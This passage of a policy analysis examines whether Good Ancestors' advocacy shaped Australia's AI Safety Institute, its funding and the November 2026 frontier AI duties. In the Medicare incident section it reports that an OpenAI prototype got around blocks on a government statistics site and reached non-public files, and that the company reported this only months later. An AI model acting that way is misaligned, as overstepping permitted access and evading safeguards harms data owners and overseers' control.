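The figures for Canada and Singapore are from Weatherall. Canada has about 50% more people than Australia, so Australia spends slightly more per person. Spending per person makes the AISI look better funded than it is, because testing a model costs about as much in a small country as in a large one. If a technical specialist costs A$250,000 a year with overheads, A$7.9 million would pay for about 32 people, less than a third of the UK institute's technical staff, and leave nothing for computing.

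The survey suggests that funding will also affect who applies. More than half of the respondents said that funding below A$10 million a year would stop them from joining. The AISI's budget exceeds that level only in 2026–27, so if respondents acted on their answers, over half would stay away from July 2027. People do not always do what they say in surveys, but specialists who can work for a frontier company or the British government have good alternatives.

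The campaign made it easier for the government to spend so little. Good Ancestors asked the Treasury for a wide range of funding that started at A$8 million a year, which let ministers come close to meeting the request by spending near the minimum. The institute will eventually get almost exactly A$8 million a year. A wide range may have been sensible when the choice seemed to be between a small institute and none.

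Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, called for A$100 million a year, about 13 times the present average, in *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* (Chaney, 2026). She argued that this would be minor in a federal budget of A$735 billion and would let Australia help write international standards while they were still open to influence. By her count, the UK institute gets 16 times as much money as the AISI, and she credited that money with winning it early access to models such as Claude Mythos. Money is only part of the reason, because Britain also started in 2023 and had years to earn the companies' trust. Australia can't earn that trust with a single budget, but it won't earn it without good testers either. Weatherall reported strong support at the July forum for a much larger budget.

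The AISI most clearly fails on funding, one of the campaign's three tests. It has enough money to understand other countries' results, advise ministers and run a few research projects, but too little to examine each major model independently, which the campaign had hoped it would do.

### Did the campaign bring it about?

On the day of the announcement, Sadler said that it "wouldn't have happened without sustained effort" from the people who had signed letters, made submissions and contacted members of parliament. He credited the campaign's supporters more than Good Ancestors, but he had organised much of that effort, and his charity relies on donors who want results.

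Good Ancestors gave more detail about its influence in its 2025 fundraising profile, where it said it had evidence that its methods worked but "can't share it all in public". The results it listed included government use of its briefs in internal decisions, a change to a fund's rules so that its grants could tackle catastrophic risks, and recommendations in government reviews. It had also briefed Australian delegates to international meetings. If the list is accurate, officials listen to the charity and sometimes act on its advice. But the list doesn't mention the institute, and outsiders can't check which decisions the briefs informed.

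At the press conference, the ministers, Ayres and Charlton, credited the Seoul commitment and did not mention the campaign. Politicians seldom credit the people who lobbied them, so this omission is only weak evidence against Sadler's claim. Startup Daily's *The Australian government is launching an AI safety institute* (2025) described the AISI as a pre-election Labor promise. That is hard to reconcile with Labor's answer to the campaign's election scorecard, which took no clear position, unless the promise was the one at Seoul.

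The ministers' explanation is some of the better evidence that the campaign had influence, because it followed the campaign's reading of the Seoul Declaration more closely than the declaration's text. The ministers may have taken that reading from the campaign, directly or through advisers and journalists. They may also have reached it on their own, because keeping a promise sounds better than responding to pressure.

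The government had reasons besides the campaign to create an institute. Several allied countries already had one. According to Information Age's *Bravo Australia to establish AI safety institute*, the Business Council of Australia, which represents large companies, and the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering had called for an institute. The Tech Policy Design Institute and Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, had done the same. Support from big business probably mattered a good deal to a government that wanted companies to adopt AI. The government was also about to publish a plan that dropped its proposed mandatory guardrails, and an institute costing A$7.5 million a year gave it something to offer people who wanted more safety.

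The campaign seems to have had more influence over whether Australia got an institute than over what the institute was like. For more than eighteen months, Good Ancestors and its allies kept putting a proposal with a model and a price to senators, candidates and two sets of ministers. This probably made the institute more likely, or brought it forward. But the government chose a leader from outside frontier AI, a broader mission and a budget near the bottom of the range, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the campaign was decisive.

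## Did Australia adopt the frontier AI law the campaign asked for?

Australia has only partly adopted the law the campaign asked for. The duties the government announced for frontier AI companies on 10 November 2026 are close to what Good Ancestors requested, but Parliament has not yet passed them. The government has not adopted the broader law the campaign sought, an Australian AI Act covering high-risk AI across the economy.

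### What Good Ancestors wanted

Good Ancestors set out its legal proposals in a white paper and a series of submissions. The May 2025 *Australian AI Policy White Paper* said the AI Act should define high-risk systems flexibly and focus on transparency and accountability. The charity also wanted frontier AI companies to publish a safety framework, explaining how they look for dangers and what they will do about them, and a scorecard for each model, listing its abilities, limits and test results.

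Good Ancestors' *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law*, which summarises a submission to the Treasury in late 2024, sets out the reasoning behind the Act most clearly. The charity argued that developers should "internalise the risks of harm" from their systems, meaning they should bear the cost themselves. An Australian clinic that builds a booking assistant on an American model cannot inspect or retrain the model. If the clinic is liable for the model's faults, it pays for harm it could not have prevented, and the developer has less reason to fix the problem. Sadler later compared this to telling Australians to install their own airbags.

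The argument is sound for faults inside the model, but businesses also choose how to use AI. If the clinic let the booking assistant recommend drug doses, the clinic would bear much of the blame. The principle that responsibility should fall on whoever can prevent the harm therefore supports duties for businesses that use AI as well as for developers.

In October 2024 Good Ancestors also asked a parliamentary committee to adapt existing security law. In its *Cyber Security Legislative Package*, the charity proposed that the law on critical infrastructure explicitly cover AI models, and that official guidance mention "AI crises" alongside terrorist attacks, floods and bushfires. Its August 2025 submission on cyber security put the AI Act second among ten recommendations, after the institute. Another recommendation was for specialised teams or procedures to respond to AI incidents.

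Good Ancestors made a narrower request on 30 April 2026. The government was planning to let ministers restrict risky suppliers to critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. Good Ancestors supported the change in *AI Transparency and Incident Reporting to Support Ministerial Directions Powers* (2026), but said ministers could not judge an AI supplier without information about its models. The charity asked for mandatory transparency from frontier developers and a system for reporting AI failures and near misses, similar to the reporting systems for aircraft and medical devices. It was willing to start with voluntary reporting to an existing agency.

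The white paper also made a much more radical proposal for the longer term, a global treaty that could cap AI capability so that nobody builds systems dramatically beyond human cognitive abilities. The treaty would also share the benefits of AI and stop AI companies from becoming more powerful than countries. Australia could not do this alone, and the case for incident reporting does not depend on it. But a company that accepts incident reporting might well oppose the treaty.

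### Was there a gap in the law?

In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended pausing the mandatory guardrails until the government had worked out which AI risks existing regulators could not handle. Good Ancestors offered its *Australian AI Legislation Stress Test* as an answer.

The survey borrowed its method from Britain's national risk assessment, as The Strategist's *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) explains. The 64 experts judged current government measures and estimated how likely each of the five threats was to cause at least "moderate" harm in Australia within five years, and how bad the harm could be. Moderate harm meant more than nine deaths, more than 18 casualties or more than A$20 million in costs.

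Between 78 and 93 per cent of the experts rated the measures inadequate, depending on the threat. The figure was highest for loss of control, where the median expert expected "catastrophic" harm if it happened, meaning more than 1,000 deaths, more than 2,000 casualties or more than A$20 billion in costs. Their top policy priority was AI that helps people carry out cyber attacks or make biological weapons. Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025) reported that 42 per cent thought this could be catastrophic. The release described the death tolls as yearly, whereas Good Ancestors said the survey's severity ratings measured the harm a threat would cause if it occurred.

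The survey is fair evidence that many specialists saw a gap, but weaker evidence of where it lay, because it did not compare each threat with the relevant statutes and regulators' powers, as a legal gap analysis would. The contributors also included Saeri, who had worked with the campaign. But the conclusion was more moderate than the headline figures. Sadler accepted that the medicines regulator should oversee AI in medical devices and the aviation regulator AI in aircraft. He complained that nobody was responsible for the general-purpose models underneath.

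### From mandatory guardrails to existing law

When the charity published the survey, the government was already backing away from a law it had proposed. In September 2024 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) opened a four-week consultation on mandatory guardrails. Husic, then the minister, said Australians wanted stronger protections and "we've listened". The proposals paper listed ten duties for organisations that develop or use high-risk AI, including testing systems, keeping records and giving people a way to challenge decisions. It suggested three ways to put these duties into law, including a dedicated AI Act.

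In November 2024, the Senate committee that had heard Sadler's evidence recommended that option, a dedicated law for high-risk AI across the whole economy, and wanted general-purpose models on the high-risk list. A majority of the committee therefore supported the campaign's law, though a majority never supported its institute. Coalition senators dissented, saying that a framework should protect national security and democratic institutions without giving up jobs and productivity.

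This did not help much once Ayres replaced Husic. Ayres preferred a "lighter touch", while Husic, now on the backbench, kept calling for a comprehensive framework. The National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 took Ayres's approach, relying on existing laws, with changes where regulators found a need. In the plan's chapter on risk, *Keep Australians safe*, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources said the AISI would advise those regulators. ADM+S, a research centre on automated decision-making, said the government had "officially abandoned" the mandatory guardrails.

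The government did not reply to the Senate committee until April 2026, about 17 months after the committee's report. In May, Charlton was still defending the decision not to have a single AI regulator.

### The case against a dedicated law

Charlton wanted existing regulators to deal with AI in their own fields. Niloufer Selvadurai, a law professor at Macquarie University, had made a similar point in Scimex's *National AI plan shifts away from 'mandatory guardrails'* (2025), a collection of expert comments. She said building on existing law avoids the gaps and overlaps that often come with separate laws for new technologies. This is a good argument against a single AI regulator for banks, hospitals and airlines, but it does not answer Sadler's complaint. A bank regulator can tell a bank to stop using a model but has no authority over how an American company trains it.

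Defining AI was also a problem. Javaan Chahl, an engineer at the University of South Australia, said it was "almost impossible" to define AI precisely enough for a court without also covering ordinary software. The white paper's flexible definitions would only postpone this problem, since a business would have to wait for an official to decide whether its product counted. A law limited to frontier AI is easier to write. California, for example, applies its incident-reporting duty to companies that train models using more than a certain amount of computing.

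Australia's size was another objection. ADM+S's *Australia's official plan for AI safety* noted that the country has limited regulatory clout because it is not a major AI power. A company could delay or withhold a product rather than meet unusual Australian demands. Good Ancestors replied that the European Union and California already required reports of serious incidents, so Australia would be joining others. Timothy Koskie, a researcher at the University of Sydney, added that Australia had a record of leading on technology laws and finding support abroad, though he acknowledged American political opposition to such rules. The American trade threat that had worried Sadler was a reason for caution, but a weaker one if Australia copied duties that companies already had to meet in California.

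Ministers had also warned that any rules would soon become outdated. That is true of detailed technical rules, but a duty to report serious incidents need not change with each new model. Charlton himself weakened the case for waiting in his July 2026 speech on AI safety. He said governments had to respond to frontier risks they could not yet fully demonstrate, because it might be too late by the time the evidence was undeniable.

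### A change of direction in July 2026

Albanese announced mandatory Australian Standards for AI on 15 July 2026. A new Office of AI in his department would draft them, and he expected legislation to reach Parliament in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. The law firm White & Case concluded in its *Australian AI Update* that the government now thought AI needed purpose-built regulation.

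This was a real change, but it only partly matched what the campaign had sought. The specific commitments were about copyright and data centres, including faster approvals for building data centres. Albanese spoke of national sovereignty and warned against leaving it to "foreign monopolies", but he still wanted frontier AI companies to invest in Australia.

A week later, several ministers published a list of safety priorities. The Attorney-General's Department included privacy reform, workplace safety and a "digital duty of care", which would require AI companies to design their products to prevent harm. These measures could do some of what the abandoned guardrails would have done, but through several laws under several ministers. Fraser (2026), in *Australia just outlined more 'AI safety' priorities*, welcomed the renewed energy but questioned whether the plan was coherent.

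On 20 August Parliament set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, with members from the government, the opposition and the crossbench. Ministers did not yet know that an AI agent had broken into a government website.

### The Medicare incident

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI model researching public spending on medicines ran into blocks on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with data from Australia's public health insurance scheme. The model got around the blocks and reached non-public files, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). Albanese said the model had obtained no personal details. The data was aggregated, and the government has since published it.

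The model was a prototype still in training. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it emailed a general inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

Good Ancestors had described something very similar ten months earlier, in its August 2025 submission. Its example was an agent that is asked to do market research and breaks into confidential databases to get the information. The charity called this "unauthorised agent actions", and 80 per cent of the experts in its survey thought government measures against it were inadequate. In the survey release, Good Ancestors had also warned that an agent might commit a crime its user had not authorised, without its maker being responsible.

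The Medicare incident was almost certainly too small to count even as moderate harm on the survey's scale. It was politically serious because it involved a health system, a foreign company and a delay of about three months.

The government commissioned a rapid review in September. The Joint Select Committee sent Albanese its early advice in October (Xinhua, *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies*, 2026). The committee wanted independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted Australian security agencies to get early access to new models as a condition of companies training them in Australia. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to the committee and said the company would support mandatory incident reporting.

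The committee may not have been pressing the government as hard as its letter suggests. David Pocock, the independent senator who had supported the institute, said Albanese's office had checked the letter before the committee sent it. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reported that a senior adviser had suggested changes and written "fine" beside some of the content. The committee's Labor and Liberal co-chairs said it was working independently. If Pocock is right, the letter is partly evidence of what Albanese's office was already prepared to accept.

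### The November 2026 obligations

On 10 November the government released the review and accepted all 18 recommendations. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported that these included considering mandatory reports of cyber incidents and of AI systems behaving in ways their makers did not intend. The review also recommended that officials examine a "failure to prevent" offence, which could close the gap the survey had identified when an agent does something criminal. But EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) pointed out that accepting a recommendation to consider a rule does not create the rule.

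The same day, separately from the review, Albanese announced six duties for frontier AI companies operating in Australia and a regulator that could impose significant penalties.

| Duty | What Good Ancestors had asked for | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Keep security controls in place during development and deployment | Adequate safeguards before a model's release | Goes further, because it covers development |
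| Manage serious risks from models | Developers to assess their models' risks and bear the cost of harm | Close on managing risk, but no announced rule on who pays for harm |
| Allow independent evaluation | Enough disclosure for the AISI and others to evaluate models | Close, and probably stronger |
| Report incidents quickly | Incident reporting, possibly voluntary at first | Stronger than the charity's minimum |
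| Publish safety and security frameworks | Safety frameworks and a scorecard for each model | Close, without the scorecards |
| Meet standards as they change with the technology | Flexible rules and an updated safety standard | Similar aim, with few details so far |

The first duty is especially relevant to the Medicare incident. In the survey report, Good Ancestors wanted an AI Act to make developers assess risks and put safeguards in place before releasing a model. A law that applied only at release would not have covered a prototype that caused trouble during training. The reporting duty might not have stopped the model either, but the Australian government would probably have learned of the incident sooner.

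Together the duties give the campaign most of what it wanted from frontier developers, but much less of what it wanted from the rest of the Australian AI Act. An employer using AI to reject job applicants, or a bank using it to refuse loans, would have had duties under the mandatory guardrails if its system counted as high-risk. The November 2026 obligations don't apply to either unless it also develops frontier models. It is also unclear how the duties would reach a foreign developer that publishes a model for anyone to download and does no other business in Australia. The survey's experts were particularly worried about misuse of such models, and 86 per cent rated existing measures inadequate.

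Reports differ on when a law will arrive, perhaps because they concern different legislation. The early 2027 date came from Albanese's July speech about the Australian Standards for AI. In November the government gave no date or penalty amounts for legislation on the six duties, and said it would consult further. It could put both sets of rules in one bill, but has not said it will. The Joint Select Committee's final report, published later that month with more than 40 recommendations, also supported an AI safety regulator. According to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, none of the recommendations was yet law. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* reported that the committee also wanted conditions on companies that train advanced models in Australia.

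### The incident or the advocacy?

The Medicare incident better explains why the government acted on frontier AI when it did. In May ministers were defending their decision not to have an AI regulator, and in November they announced one. White described the new duties as the government's response to the incident. The duties also covered the development stage, where the problem had occurred, and required the prompt reporting that OpenAI had failed to provide.

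Albanese promised AI legislation in July, two months before OpenAI told the government about the Medicare incident. Ministers had already decided that existing law was not enough, at least for copyright and data centres. Without the incident, Australia would probably still have had some kind of AI law in 2027, but it might have included little on the safety of frontier models.

The main evidence for the campaign's influence is that four of the six duties are close to things Good Ancestors had asked the government for in writing. The April 2026 submission asked for incident reporting seven weeks before the model entered the Medicare site. But the government could have found the same ideas in European or Californian law, or in the safety frameworks that AI companies already publish voluntarily. Good Ancestors had also been arguing for a law throughout the period when the government dropped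 the mandatory guardrails, so its arguments were not enough to persuade ministers without the incident.

The charity's public record does not settle the matter. Good Ancestors appears to have published no response to the National AI Plan or the November announcement, and there is no sign that it gave evidence to the Joint Select Committee. It may have worked privately, as it often does. Most plausibly, its advocacy made the duties familiar to officials, who then had something ready to propose when Albanese needed an answer to OpenAI.
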